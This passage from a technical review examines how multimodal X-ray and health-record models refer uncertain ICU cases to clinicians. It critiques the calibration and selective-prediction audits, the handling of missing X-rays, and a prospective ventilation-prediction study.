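With the adjustment, 18 more cases were referred than with plain entropy. By the published accuracies, the model was wrong on 7 of these 18 (39%), compared with 36% of the 108 cases already referred using plain entropy. The extra referrals were about as useful as the earlier ones, so lowering the threshold for all patients until 18 more cases were referred might have worked equally well. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues also chose $\beta$ on the same 882 cases they used for evaluation, which tends to make the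 result look better than it would on new patients. They describe the improvement as modest and attribute this to the limited variety of missing data.

The formula has a more basic weakness for confident predictions, because multiplying a small entropy leaves it small. If a hospital applied it to a mortality model in which the X-ray had half of the total importance, a missing X-ray would multiply the entropy by 1.2 with $\beta=0.4$. For a patient with a predicted risk of 2%, the entropy would rise from 0.14 to 0.17 on the same scale, far below any practical threshold, even if the missing X-ray would have shown a collapsed lung. The importance is also an average over all patients, so it doesn't reflect that the X-ray matters more for someone who is short of breath.

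Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that the adjustment may count the same uncertainty twice, since a network with less evidence may already give a less confident prediction. Separate conformal thresholds for each pattern of missing inputs avoid this problem, because each threshold depends on the model's errors on patients with that pattern.

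## Audits of whether uncertain cases can be safely referred to clinicians

MedCertAIn's selective prediction scores were all for predicting death. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (March 2026), Lechuga López and colleagues audited referral for 25 diagnoses, using models designed more for accuracy than for reliable uncertainty estimates. They conclude that referring uncertain cases can make performance substantially worse, and attribute this to poor calibration for patients who have the condition. Their tables suggest that the rarity of many conditions explains much of the result.

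### Results for 25 conditions

The diagnoses are the same 25 as in the original MedFuse study. The training set contained 7,841 patients, each with an X-ray and a record. The rarest condition, a group of upper respiratory diseases, affected 6.3% of them, and the most common, fluid and electrolyte disorders, affected 45.5%. Lechuga López and colleagues trained each model five times and averaged the scores over the conditions. Expected calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points.

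| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.681 | 0.625 | −0.056 | 1.42 |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 | −0.011 | 9.41 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | −0.034 | 2.08 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | −0.049 | 2.54 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | −0.046 | 2.32 |
| MedFuse, temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | −0.034 | 1.97 |
| MedFuse, loss upweighting | 0.742 | 0.764 | +0.022 | 4.88 |
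| MedFuse, group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.729 | −0.014 | 8.31 |

Lechuga López and colleagues write that "multimodal fusion substantially degrades selective prediction". If this means that a fused model does worse under referral than a single-modality one, the results in the table contradict it, because MedFuse's selective AUROC is 0.705, compared with 0.625 for the record-only model and 0.643 for the X-ray-only model. If it means that referral lowers MedFuse's own score, it is true, but the record-only model's score fell more. Referral lowered the average AUROC of all five unmodified models, so the problem is not specific to fusion.

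Poor calibration also does not clearly explain the losses from referral. Fusion raised the average ECE from 1.42 to 2.08, but both values are low. The X-ray model had by far the highest ECE and lost the least from referral. The three models with an ECE above 4 have the three best values in the "Difference" column, the opposite of what one would expect if poor calibration caused the losses.

### Calibration among patients who have the condition

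To explain the losses, Lechuga López and colleagues calculate ECE separately for patients with and without each condition. MedFuse's ECE averaged 49.2 points among patients with the condition and 8.9 among those without it. The researchers interpret this as severe miscalibration that the ordinary ECE of 2.08 does not show.

But a perfectly calibrated model can have an even larger gap, as the earlier example of 100 patients with a 20% risk of death showed. If a condition affects 10% of patients and a model gives everyone a 10% risk, the gap is 90 points among patients with the condition and 10 among the rest. Removing the 90-point gap would mean giving every patient with the condition a risk of 100%, which a calibrated model could do only if it predicted perfectly.

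The two gaps are also linked. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients with the condition, $m_1$ their average predicted risk and $m_0$ the average predicted risk of everyone else. The gaps are $g_1=1-m_1$ and $g_0=m_0$. If the average prediction equals the true share, then $\pi m_1+(1-\pi)m_0=\pi$, and rearranging gives

$$\pi g_1=(1-\pi)g_0 .$$

If a model's average predicted risk matches a prevalence of 10%, the average gap between predicted risk and outcome must be nine times as large among patients with the condition as among the rest. All 25 conditions in the audit affected fewer than half of the patients, so a model with the right average risk should have a larger error among those who had the condition.

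Gastrointestinal bleeding affected 7.1% of patients. A model that gave everyone a 7.1% risk would have gaps of 92.9 and 7.1 points. The record-only model behaved much like that, with gaps of 91.6 and 6.9 points and an AUROC of 0.628.

Weak ranking accounts for many of the largest gaps. Eight conditions each affected fewer than 13% of patients. MedFuse ranked patients poorly for five of them, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.71 and gaps of 87 to 92 points among patients with those conditions. For the other three, the AUROCs were 0.82 to 0.86 and the gaps were 42 to 51 points. The class-specific error therefore mostly reflects how well the model can identify patients with a rare condition, which recalibration cannot improve.

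Lechuga López and colleagues repeated the calculation with 5 to 50 bins, and MedFuse's average gap stayed between 49.2 and 49.8 points, so the gap is not an artefact of the number of bins. This does not address the objection above, because the 90-point gap in the example would also be the same with any number of bins.

The paper also defines the measure inconsistently. Its formula groups patients by the class the model predicts, but its text groups them by whether they have the condition. Grouping by prediction would be a fair test of calibration, since a calibrated model would pass it, but the published numbers almost certainly group patients by the true condition. MedFuse's gap for upper respiratory diseases was 92 points. If this gap were for patients with a predicted risk above 50%, the model would have to give risks above 90% to a group in which almost nobody was ill. If patients were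 instead grouped by the true condition, the gap means that those with the disease received an average predicted risk of about 8%.

Lechuga López and colleagues call this error "overconfidence in positive predictions", but the model gave most of these patients a low risk of illness, so the danger is a missed diagnosis rather than a false alarm.

### Why referral can lower the AUROC of a calibrated model

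For a rare condition, selective AUROC can fall as a model refers uncertain patients to clinicians, even when the model's uncertainty is exactly right. Lechuga López and colleagues expect it to rise steadily. The following invented model predicts a condition that affects 71 of 1,000 patients.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 |
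| 50% | 50 | 25 |

The observed frequencies match the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the gap among patients with the condition is 73 points. Since no risk is above 50%, the patients with the highest risk also have the highest entropy, and the hospital refers them first.

| Patients referred | AUROC of the rest | Patients with the condition among the rest |
|---|---|---|
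| none | 0.83 | 71 of 1,000 (7.1%) |
| 50 | 0.76 | 46 of 950 (4.8%) |
| 200 | 0.50 | 16 of 800 (2.0%) |

Referring 200 patients sends 55 of the 71 who have the condition to a clinician. If the hospital treats everyone else as free of the condition, it is wrong for 2.0% of them, compared with 7.1% without referral. This is a good result for referring only 20% of patients. Selective AUROC is still poor, because the model gives all the remaining patients the same predicted risk and so cannot rank them.

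The audit's results for individual conditions fit this explanation. MedFuse's selective AUROC was higher than its ordinary AUROC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients, but for only one of the 16 rarer ones. The table shows some examples, with results for loss upweighting, a change in training discussed below.

| Condition | Prevalence | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Selective AUROC, upweighted |
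|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory diseases | 6.3% | 0.649 | 0.532 | 0.707 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 8.0% | 0.856 | 0.560 | 0.872 |
| Conduction disorders | 10.8% | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.860 |
| Diabetes with complications | 11.8% | 0.855 | 0.676 | 0.901 |
| Shock | 18.0% | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.886 |
| Respiratory failure | 28.4% | 0.817 | 0.872 | 0.826 |
| Heart failure | 31.0% | 0.792 | 0.842 | 0.840 |
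| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45.5% | 0.718 | 0.755 | 0.727 |

The largest loss was for acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke. MedFuse ranked patients very well for this condition, with an AUROC of 0.856, but the AUROC fell to 0.560 when averaged over the referral rates, so weak ranking cannot explain the loss. Rarity doesn't fully explain the losses either, because conduction disorders and diabetes with complications are about equally common and MedFuse ranked both well, but only diabetes showed a loss. This is probably because some patients with conduction disorders are easy to identify on the X-ray, perhaps by their pacemakers. MedFuse would give these patients risks well above 50%, so their entropy would be low and the model would keep them rather than refer them.

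Conditions with higher error among the patients who had them tended to have lower selective scores, and the correlation was statistically significant for MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra. But prevalence and ranking affect both the error and the scores, so the two would be correlated even in calibrated models. Lechuga López and colleagues name the imbalance between ill and healthy patients as a probable major cause. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a simulation that keeps MedFuse's predicted risks and draws artificial outcomes from them, so that a patient with a 20% risk has the condition in 20% of the draws. The model would then be perfectly calibrated. If selective AUROC still fell for the rare conditions, miscalibration could not be the cause.

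A hospital can still miss patients whose predictions look safe to accept. In the invented example, 16 of the 800 patients whose predictions the hospital accepts have the condition. Because their entropy is the same as everyone else's in that group, changing the threshold would not single them out, though a better model might.

### Three attempts to improve referral

Temperature scaling lowered MedFuse's average ECE slightly, from 2.08 to 1.97. Its selective AUROC stayed at 0.705, as expected, because temperature scaling cannot change the order of the entropies. Loss upweighting, which makes errors on patients with a rare condition count for more during training, had the largest effect of the three methods. It raised MedFuse's selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764 and its selective AUPRC from 0.396 to 0.532. Group-aware priors, a Bayesian method meant to help networks handle changes in the mix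 of patient groups, raised the same two metrics to 0.729 and 0.474. Upweighting also raised the selective AUROC of the other two fused models, from 0.677 to 0.721 for DrFuse and from 0.661 to 0.699 for MeTra.

Lechuga López and colleagues nevertheless describe the gains from upweighting as small, dependent on the condition and rarely significant. A one-third increase in selective AUPRC is not small, but the wide spread in selective AUROC gives them some reason for caution. It is ±0.136 for ordinary MedFuse and ±0.098 for the upweighted version, compared with about ±0.005 for ordinary AUROC.

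The gains from upweighting vary with the condition's prevalence. Upweighting raised MedFuse's selective AUROC for all 17 conditions with a prevalence below 24% and lowered it for all eight with a prevalence above 28%. Such a clean split is unlikely to be due to chance. Upweighting raises the predicted risks for rare conditions, which brings the predictions for more of the patients who have them close to or above 50%. Referral based on entropy then no longer selects just the highest-risk patients, and the cases the model keeps include some confident predictions that the condition is present.

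However, upweighting makes the predicted risks far too high. Judging from the published figures, the average risk of gastrointestinal bleeding predicted by upweighted MedFuse was about 40%, while about 7% of patients had the condition. The ordinary ECE for this condition was only 7.2 points, but adaptive ECE, which puts equal numbers of patients in each bin, was 33.4.

The ordinary measure seems to compare the model's confidence in its yes-or-no answer with how often that answer is right, so a 40% risk counts as 60% confidence in "no". The adaptive measure seems to use the predicted risk itself. This difference would explain why MedFuse's gap among patients with the condition averages 49 points by the ordinary measure and 66 by the adaptive one. If two of these patients have predicted risks of 30% and 70%, the model is wrong about the first and right about the second. Both answers have a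 confidence of 70%, so the ordinary measure puts them in the same bin, where their errors partly cancel.

Averaged over the conditions, upweighting raised MedFuse's adaptive ECE from 2.9 to 20.3 points and its Brier score from 0.135 to 0.197. Predicting each condition's training-set prevalence for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.157, which is better than the upweighted model's. MedCertAIn's higher selective scores also came with a higher ECE, but the increase was much smaller.

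If a hospital recalibrated the upweighted risks before showing them to clinicians, it would have to calculate the entropies before recalibrating. Recalculating the entropies from the recalibrated risks would move the highest-risk patients back to the front of the referral queue.

### Averages that include impractical referral rates

Selective scores also give a lot of weight to referral rates that no hospital would use. When Lechuga López and colleagues tested MedCertAIn, the strictest rate left about 12 patients unreferred. Patients who remain at such rates usually have a very low risk. If each had a 2% risk of death, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 12 died.

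AUROC compares patients who died with survivors, so it is undefined for a group in which everyone survived. The software must then skip that referral rate or insert a number. Suppose 20 of the 100 rates have no deaths and the software uses 0.5 for them, while the AUROC is 0.80 at the other 80. The average falls to 0.74, a loss about as large as the gain from upweighting. If exactly one of the 12 patients died, the AUROC depends entirely on where that patient's predicted risk ranks, from 1 if it is the highest to 0 if it is the lowest.

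In the audit, Lechuga López and colleagues note that the selective scores collapse at extreme thresholds, where the remaining patients become highly imbalanced, but they still summarise each model's performance by the area under the whole curve. Scores for rare diagnoses reach this point sooner than scores for death.

The average weights every referral rate equally, so rates of 50% and above determine half of the score. For a ward that can review one patient in five, the results near 20% are the relevant ones.

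### Counting errors at a fixed workload

A more useful audit would set the share of patients referred to match what clinicians can review, for example 10% or 20%, and count the missed diagnoses and false alarms among the rest. It would also compare these counts with those from referring the same number of patients at random, since random referral also removes some errors.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) evaluates a system that reads written notes and referred 27.7% of its predictions for review. Accuracy was 84.4% on the remaining predictions, compared with 71.5% on all cases. Referral caught 60.4% of the errors (about 861) and missed about 564, whereas random referral would have caught about 27.7%. These figures correspond to about 5,000 test cases. Roughly six in ten referred predictions were wrong, so checking them was a reasonable use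 of a reviewer's time.

*CURA* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models that predict clinical risk. For mortality, it plots missed events against the reduction in clinicians' workload, and its method missed fewer events than the competing methods at most workloads. It also reports false reassurance, meaning high-risk patients whom the model confidently classifies as safe. An average over referral rates does not show how many such patients there are.

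Neither system uses images, so these results cannot show whether referral catches patients whose X-ray is missing, old or damaged. The 25-condition audit can't show this either, because it included only patients with both inputs and did not group them by the age or quality of the X-ray. Moayedikia and Azizi both grouped results by which modalities were missing, and Azizi also grouped them by how much the predictions from different inputs disagreed. But both measured the coverage of prediction sets or intervals, and they used non-clinical data.

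The invented results below show why the division matters. The hospital refers 200 of 1,000 patients.

| State of the inputs | Patients | Referred | Errors among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and recent | 600 | 120 | 24 of 480 (5%) |
| No X-ray | 200 | 60 | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| X-ray more than a day old | 150 | 18 | 13 of 132 (10%) |
| Damaged X-ray | 50 | 2 | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 200 | 56 of 800 (7%) |

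The overall error rate of 7% may be acceptable, but the model accepts nearly all the damaged X-rays and is wrong for a quarter of those patients. This failure is expected if damaged images produce confident predictions. The hospital could use a separate rule to refer every patient whose X-ray fails a quality check, which would add at most 48 reviews.

The first three groups are easy to identify from files and timestamps. Identifying disagreement requires a separate model for each modality. The audit could then classify a patient's inputs as conflicting if the two predicted risks differ by more than a preset amount. These patients would overlap with the other groups, so they need their own comparison. Damage is the hardest to identify because someone has to inspect the inputs, and the groups would often be small. For example, with 12 errors among 48 patients, the true error rate could plausibly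 be from 15% to 39%. Researchers could enlarge the group by artificially damaging clean images, provided they report the artificial and real cases separately.

### How clinicians respond to a referral

Counting errors among accepted predictions does not measure what happens to referred patients. Retrospective studies often assume that clinicians decide as well as they would without a model. The orthopaedic study, for example, includes a hypothetical calculation in which reviewers correct 70% of the errors referred to them.

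In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or any combination. The model combined the chest X-ray with vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data, so its inputs resembled those of the intensive-care models.

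Each clinician first assessed three patients without the model and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced predictions likely to do harm with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. No entropy threshold in this field is nearly that accurate. The table covers only the decisions for which the software would withhold the prediction.

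| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model was deferring | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without a model, but it did not reduce missed treatments, which were as common after the message as after a wrong prediction. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments with the message and 31% without the model, a statistically significant difference. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure.

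Every clinician first assessed the patients without the model, so the order of the cases could account for part of the increase. The order cannot explain the similar rates of missed treatment in the two groups that used the model, because clinicians were randomly assigned to those groups. The study was also an online survey, so wrong decisions harmed no one.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Another possibility is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other diagnoses. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with the message than without the model among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and 2 points higher among those who had. Experience with these tools may help, but the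 experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups was significant.

The message gave no reason for the referral. A clinician who reads that the latest X-ray is 30 hours old, or that the X-ray and the record suggest different diagnoses, knows what to check next and has less reason to take the referral as reassurance. The experiment did not include such a message, and a model that outputs only its entropy could not produce one.

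## Evidence from hospital records and prospective use

Most experiments described so far started from patients with complete inputs. Far fewer patients in hospital records have complete inputs, and those without an X-ray differ from those with one.

### How many patients have an X-ray

In the MIMIC-IV data behind *MoE-Health*, only 37.4% of 31,088 admissions had a record, an X-ray and clinical notes. X-rays were missing from 60.7% of admissions and notes from 23.5%, and the two tended to be missing together. Only 8% of the admissions without notes had an X-ray, compared with 49% of those with notes. If X-rays and notes were missing independently, about 30% of admissions would have all three inputs. Tests that delete each input independently, as Sharma and colleagues did for GLR-MM, do not reproduce this pattern.

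Other studies of the same Boston hospital give very different figures for how often an X-ray is available. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, found an X-ray for 7,149 of 26,947 ICU stays. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, found one for 1,367 of 20,000 hospital patients.

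| Study | Patients | X-rays that count | Share with an X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MoE-Health* | hospital admissions with intensive care | linked to the admission | 39.3% |
| Yin and colleagues | ICU stays of at least 48 hours | 24 hours before to 48 hours after ICU admission | 26.5% |
| DrFuse | ICU stays | first 48 hours | 17.9% |
| Liang and colleagues | adults discharged alive, with or without intensive care | between admission and discharge | 6.8% |

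The figures differ because the researchers counted different groups of patients and accepted different X-rays, so no single figure describes how often intensive-care patients lack an X-ray. MIMIC-CXR also has gaps because of how its curators selected patients. In Liang and colleagues' data, 61% of the patients without an X-ray image had a radiology report, so their doctors had ordered imaging of some kind. Some of these images were probably chest X-rays that MIMIC-CXR does not hold.

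Yin and colleagues report that fusion improved predictions for patients with both inputs, mainly for diseases that require information from both. When the data had realistic gaps, the benefit shrank quickly unless the model was designed for missing inputs. They used the latest X-ray taken before the time of prediction, and an X-ray network alone reached an AUROC of 0.688 for mortality, close to the result in the DDL-CXR study and far below MeTra's. This strengthens the suspicion that images taken after the time of prediction inflated the early results.

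### Why a missing X-ray is informative

Doctors order X-rays for patients they are worried about, so the order is evidence that a patient may be ill before anyone looks at the image. Suppose 1,000 patients have similar records, and 200 of them have a serious lung problem. Clinicians can see who is struggling to breathe, and they X-ray 80% of those 200 patients but only 30% of the other 800. Of the 400 patients with an X-ray, 160 (40%) have the lung problem, compared with 40 (7%) of the 600 without one. A model that ignores whether an X-ray exists would assign all 1,000 patients a 20% risk before using any image.

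Statisticians distinguish three situations. Let $\delta$ be 1 if the X-ray is present and 0 if it is missing. The X-ray is missing completely at random if the probability of $\delta$ is the same for all patients, as when a server fails. It is missing at random if that probability depends only on data the model has, such as a recorded oxygen saturation. It is missing not at random if the probability still depends on something the model lacks:

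$$P(\delta\mid x_{\text{obs}},u)\neq P(\delta\mid x_{\text{obs}}),$$

where $x_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed data and $u$ is the patient's true state of health. The 1,000 patients are an example, because their records look alike and the clinicians acted on what they saw at the bedside.

An incomplete archive changes the risk associated with a missing X-ray. If a database holds only half of the X-rays in the example, 200 patients have an image, and 40% of them still have the lung problem. The other 800 now include many patients whose X-ray exists elsewhere, and 120 of them (15%) have the problem. A model trained on this database would estimate a 15% risk for a patient without an X-ray, but the correct figure in a hospital with a complete archive is 7%.

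### A model that uses the pattern of missing inputs

Liang and colleagues built CRL-MMNAR, a model designed for inputs that are missing not at random. It predicts readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital, and intensive care or death within 90 days. Its possible inputs are a structured record, a discharge summary, radiology reports and a chest X-ray. The table leaves out 74 patients who had an X-ray but no discharge summary.

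| Inputs present | Patients | Readmitted | Later intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured record only | 4,734 | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| Record and radiology report | 2,222 | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Record and discharge summary | 2,468 | 12.7% | 2.6% |
| Record, report and summary | 9,209 | 14.4% | 4.6% |
| All four | 1,293 | 20.7% | 7.1% |

Patients with more inputs were more likely to need intensive care later. Patients with a record and a radiology report had the lowest readmission rate, so readmission did not follow the same order. Recording only how many inputs are missing, and not which ones, would therefore lose information.

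CRL-MMNAR first trains a separate predictor for each input and passes only the predicted log-odds to the fusion step. A small network then converts the pattern of available inputs into weights for their features, so a discharge summary can count differently for patients with and without an X-ray. CRL-MMNAR also hides some inputs during training and penalises the network if it reconstructs their features badly.

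The last step, which Liang and colleagues call a rectifier, corrects the predicted risk using the average error for each pattern $\delta$ among $n_\delta$ held-out patients:

$$\hat\tau_\delta=\frac{1}{n_\delta}\sum_{i:\,\delta_i=\delta}(y_i-\hat p_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted risk. In the worked example, the readmission rate among patients with only a structured record is eight percentage points higher than predicted, so the rectifier raises a new patient's predicted risk from 30% to 38%. It skips corrections smaller than a threshold chosen on validation data.

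The team compared the model with 13 others on 4,000 test patients. In the table, "constant" gives every patient the average risk.

| Outcome | AUROC, best other model | AUROC, CRL-MMNAR | Brier, constant | Brier, best other model | Brier, CRL-MMNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.741 | 0.773 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Intensive care | 0.845 | 0.868 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Death | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.021 |

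The improvement in the Brier score matters here because the Brier score depends on the predicted probabilities as well as their order. For readmission, adding the pattern-aware fusion step to a basic model raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.735. Reconstruction raised it to 0.758, and the rectifier with final calibration raised it to 0.773. The first gain may partly reflect a better fusion network, because the basic model joined the features end to end. The rectifier adds the same amount to the prediction for every patient with the same pattern, so its gain must come from better comparisons between patients with different patterns.

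These results provide little evidence about X-rays, since only 271 of the test patients had one. Most of the differences in pattern involved notes and reports. The model also used some documents filed up to 24 hours after discharge, so the test does not show how well the model would work in real time.

Liang and colleagues attribute the correction to decisions about care that accompany data collection. An average error can have other causes, such as a badly fitted model or gaps in the archive, and the rectifier cannot separate these causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet assessed the model on data missing for non-clinical reasons. A hospital that changed its rules on who gets an X-ray would have to estimate the corrections again.

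They also tested the method on eICU, a database from 208 American hospitals, where the AUROC for predicting death in hospital rose from 0.928 to 0.946. The "modalities" in this test were ten groups of variables from the structured record, such as vital signs and medications, with no images.

### When the next hospital selects patients differently

In a hospital that X-rays every intensive-care patient each morning, having an X-ray does not indicate that a patient is very ill. In the example of 1,000 patients, having an X-ray raised the probability of a lung problem from 20% to 40%. In the hospital with routine X-rays, the probability would stay at 20%, and a model trained in the example's hospital would overestimate the risk for most patients there.

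*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general version of this problem, in which datasets differ in which patients they enrol. Choosing only patients who had an X-ray can create such a difference, although the paper does not study that case. Its example is a clinic that enrols older people with Alzheimer's disease and younger people without it. Brain volume and memory both decline with age, so a model can learn to treat signs of old age as signs of the disease. For a healthy 85-year-old, the brain scan and the memory test may then both support the wrong diagnosis, so agreement between modalities that share a bias is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

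In a simple example from the paper, disease and a background factor each take the value +1 or −1. The two match in 90% of patients in the first dataset and 10% in the second. A rule that predicts disease from the background factor alone is therefore wrong for 10% of patients in the first dataset and 90% in the second. The example also includes a measurement equal to disease plus background plus some noise. A rule that subtracts the background from this measurement is wrong for 2.3% of patients in both datasets.

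In practice, nobody tells the model which features represent the background. DISCERN looks for a combination of features, $U$, whose distribution among patients with the same disease state changes between datasets. It then subtracts the evidence that $U$ alone provides:

$$T_s(z)=\log\frac{p(z\mid s)}{p(z\mid 0)}-\log\frac{p(U\mid s)}{p(U\mid 0)}.$$

The first term is the evidence from all features $z$ that the patient is in disease state $s$ rather than the reference state 0. The theory requires at least three source datasets with different enrolment, and features that follow a normal distribution within each state.

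On simulated patients with the enrolment pattern reversed, the correction raised the AUROC for recognising the hidden disease state from 0.043 to 0.883 in one setting and from 0.265 to 0.825 in another. When the new dataset had an even stronger version of the original pattern, the uncorrected model did better, at 0.995 against 0.880 in the first setting, because the shortcut helped it. The correction failed when the network learned its own features from the simulated data, with AUROCs of 0.118 and 0.306 under reversal. The theory therefore does not yet cover a network that learns from raw images.

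Zhu and colleagues then trained models to predict death in one intensive-care database and tested them in another. The AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.818 for models trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV, and from 0.777 to 0.812 in the other direction. A competing method with a different network reached 0.820 on MIMIC-IV. They call the results exploratory because they had looked at some of the target data during earlier development. They do not mention using X-rays in this test.

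Zhu and colleagues cite *MedMod* (Elsharief, Shurrab and colleagues, 2025) for work on X-rays and records, and note that it covers only one health system. According to Yin and colleagues, it compares early, joint and late fusion but does not systematically test missing modalities. Their own benchmark, CareBench, adds such tests but again uses only the MIMIC databases. Neither benchmark can show how an X-ray model behaves when clinicians' ordering habits change.

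### When disagreement is a clinical finding

Cancer care has better evidence than intensive care on what it can mean when an image and a series of laboratory tests disagree. Tumours release DNA fragments, called circulating tumour DNA, into the blood, and doctors can measure them repeatedly during treatment. *From discordance to clinical decision support* (Zheng, Chi and Guo, 2026) reviews how often the blood test and the scan disagree.

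The two tests often disagreed, but how often varied with the disease and the definition. They classified the response to treatment differently in 25.3% of 821 patients with cancer of the upper throat. They disagreed in 3 of 18 patients with advanced urinary or genital cancers, and in 11 of 50 patients after surgery for pancreatic cancer.

In 10 of those 11 pancreatic cases, the scan showed that the cancer had returned but the blood test was negative. Two of the three disagreements in the urinary and genital cancers involved patients who later developed tumours in the brain or spinal cord. Some tumours release little DNA into the blood, especially if they are small or in certain parts of the body. A negative blood test can therefore be accurate even when a tumour is growing, and the doctor can learn something about the tumour from it. A model that averaged the two results would report a moderate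 risk for a patient whose cancer had returned.

The blood test can also add information when the scan looks unremarkable. Among patients with advanced lung cancer whose scans showed stable disease, a model based on repeated blood tests separated a group with a median survival of 7.1 months from one with a median of 22.3 months.

Two randomised trials tested whether patients benefit when doctors act on a disagreement between a blood test and a scan, and their results differed. In PADA-1, patients with advanced breast cancer had a rising level of a particular mutation in the blood but no growth on scans. Those who switched hormone treatment lived longer without their cancer progressing. In ALTAIR, 243 patients had tumour DNA in the blood after treatment for bowel cancer but nothing visible on scans. The median time without disease was 9.30 months with an additional drug and 5.55 months without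 it, but the difference was not statistically significant (hazard ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.05). PADA-1 used a specific mutation for which another drug was available, whereas a general signal that two tests disagree gives a doctor much less guidance on what to do.

Zheng and colleagues propose five labels for disagreement, and a patient can have several. The labels cover opposite directions of change, different timing, a tumour site that the blood test represents poorly, a new mutation, and technical error. The researchers would first check the dates and quality of both tests, then repeat the measurement, and call the disagreement persistent only if two consecutive assessments show it. They also want models to abstain when data are poor or the tests were taken too far apart. The proposal still needs a prospective study.

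An X-ray and an intensive-care record could disagree for similar reasons. Clear lungs on the X-ray and falling oxygen saturation in the record might mean that the X-ray is old, the sensor is loose, or the patient has a clot in the lung, which often leaves an X-ray looking normal. A new X-ray would help in the first case and a new sensor in the second, but the third would need a different scan. A clinician could not choose between them based only on the size of the disagreement.

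### The gated model at UC San Diego

*Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction* (Lu and Nemati, 2026) studied a model that combines X-rays and records. The study tested the model on new patients in two medical ICUs at UC San Diego from October 2024 to May 2025. Every hour, the model updates its estimate of whether a patient will need, within 24 hours, invasive mechanical ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube.

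The new model extends Vent.io, an earlier model from the same group that uses only the record. Vent.io receives 50 vital signs and laboratory values, along with medications, earlier illnesses and other data. It also receives the time since each value was last measured, and a learned function reduces the influence of old values. The new model adds an image network that was already trained on many medical images. If $h_e$ are the features from the record and $h_c$ those from the X-ray, a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 combines them:

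$$g=\sigma(W[h_e;h_c]+b),\qquad h=(1-g)\,h_e+g\,h_c .$$

With a gate of 0.2, the fused features are 80% record and 20% X-ray. The model learns $W$ and $b$ from the outcomes, so the gate resembles the reliability weights of Palo and colleagues, and a low value does not necessarily mean the image is bad. Lu and Nemati report no gate values, so it is unclear when the model relied on the X-ray.

The software used a patient's latest X-ray until a newer one arrived. If a patient had no X-ray from the ICU, it accepted one that another department had taken in the previous 72 hours. It stopped using vital signs and laboratory values after 24 hours, but the paper gives no such limit for an X-ray from the current stay. The gate also does not receive the image's age. An X-ray that showed clear lungs on Monday therefore contributes the same features on Wednesday, although the gate may give them less weight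 if the record changes. Unlike DDL-CXR, the model does not try to generate an updated image.

Lu and Nemati excluded patients without a matching X-ray. They developed and tested the model on 21,459 earlier ICU encounters, while the earlier Vent.io study had used 26,045 from the same health system and years. If both studies started from the same patients, about 82% had a matching X-ray, and the new model would have given no prediction for the other 18%. The share with a matching X-ray is at least twice that in any of the MIMIC cohorts above, which again suggests that many X-rays are missing from MIMIC because of how its curators built the archive.

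The prospective results compare Vent.io, two versions of the gated model with different image networks, and physicians' predictions. The counts for the models are the smallest whole numbers that reproduce the published percentages.

| Predictor | AUROC | Correct alarms among patients who needed ventilation | False alarms among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | – | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 233 (4%) |
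| Vent.io, record only | 0.752 | 17 of 23 (74%) | 105 of 166 (63%) |
| Gated model, REMEDIS | 0.860 | 9 of 23 (39%) | 28 of 166 (17%) |
| Gated model, MedInsight | 0.858 | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 166 (9%) |

The physicians' and models' results have different denominators. The paper describes 247 encounters, 14 of them with ventilation, and the physicians' results fit those numbers. The models' results fit 23 cases with ventilation and 166 without. Excluding patients who had no X-ray could explain the smaller total, but not the increase in ventilated patients from 14 to 23. The paper states that all predictions came from matched times and does not explain the difference.

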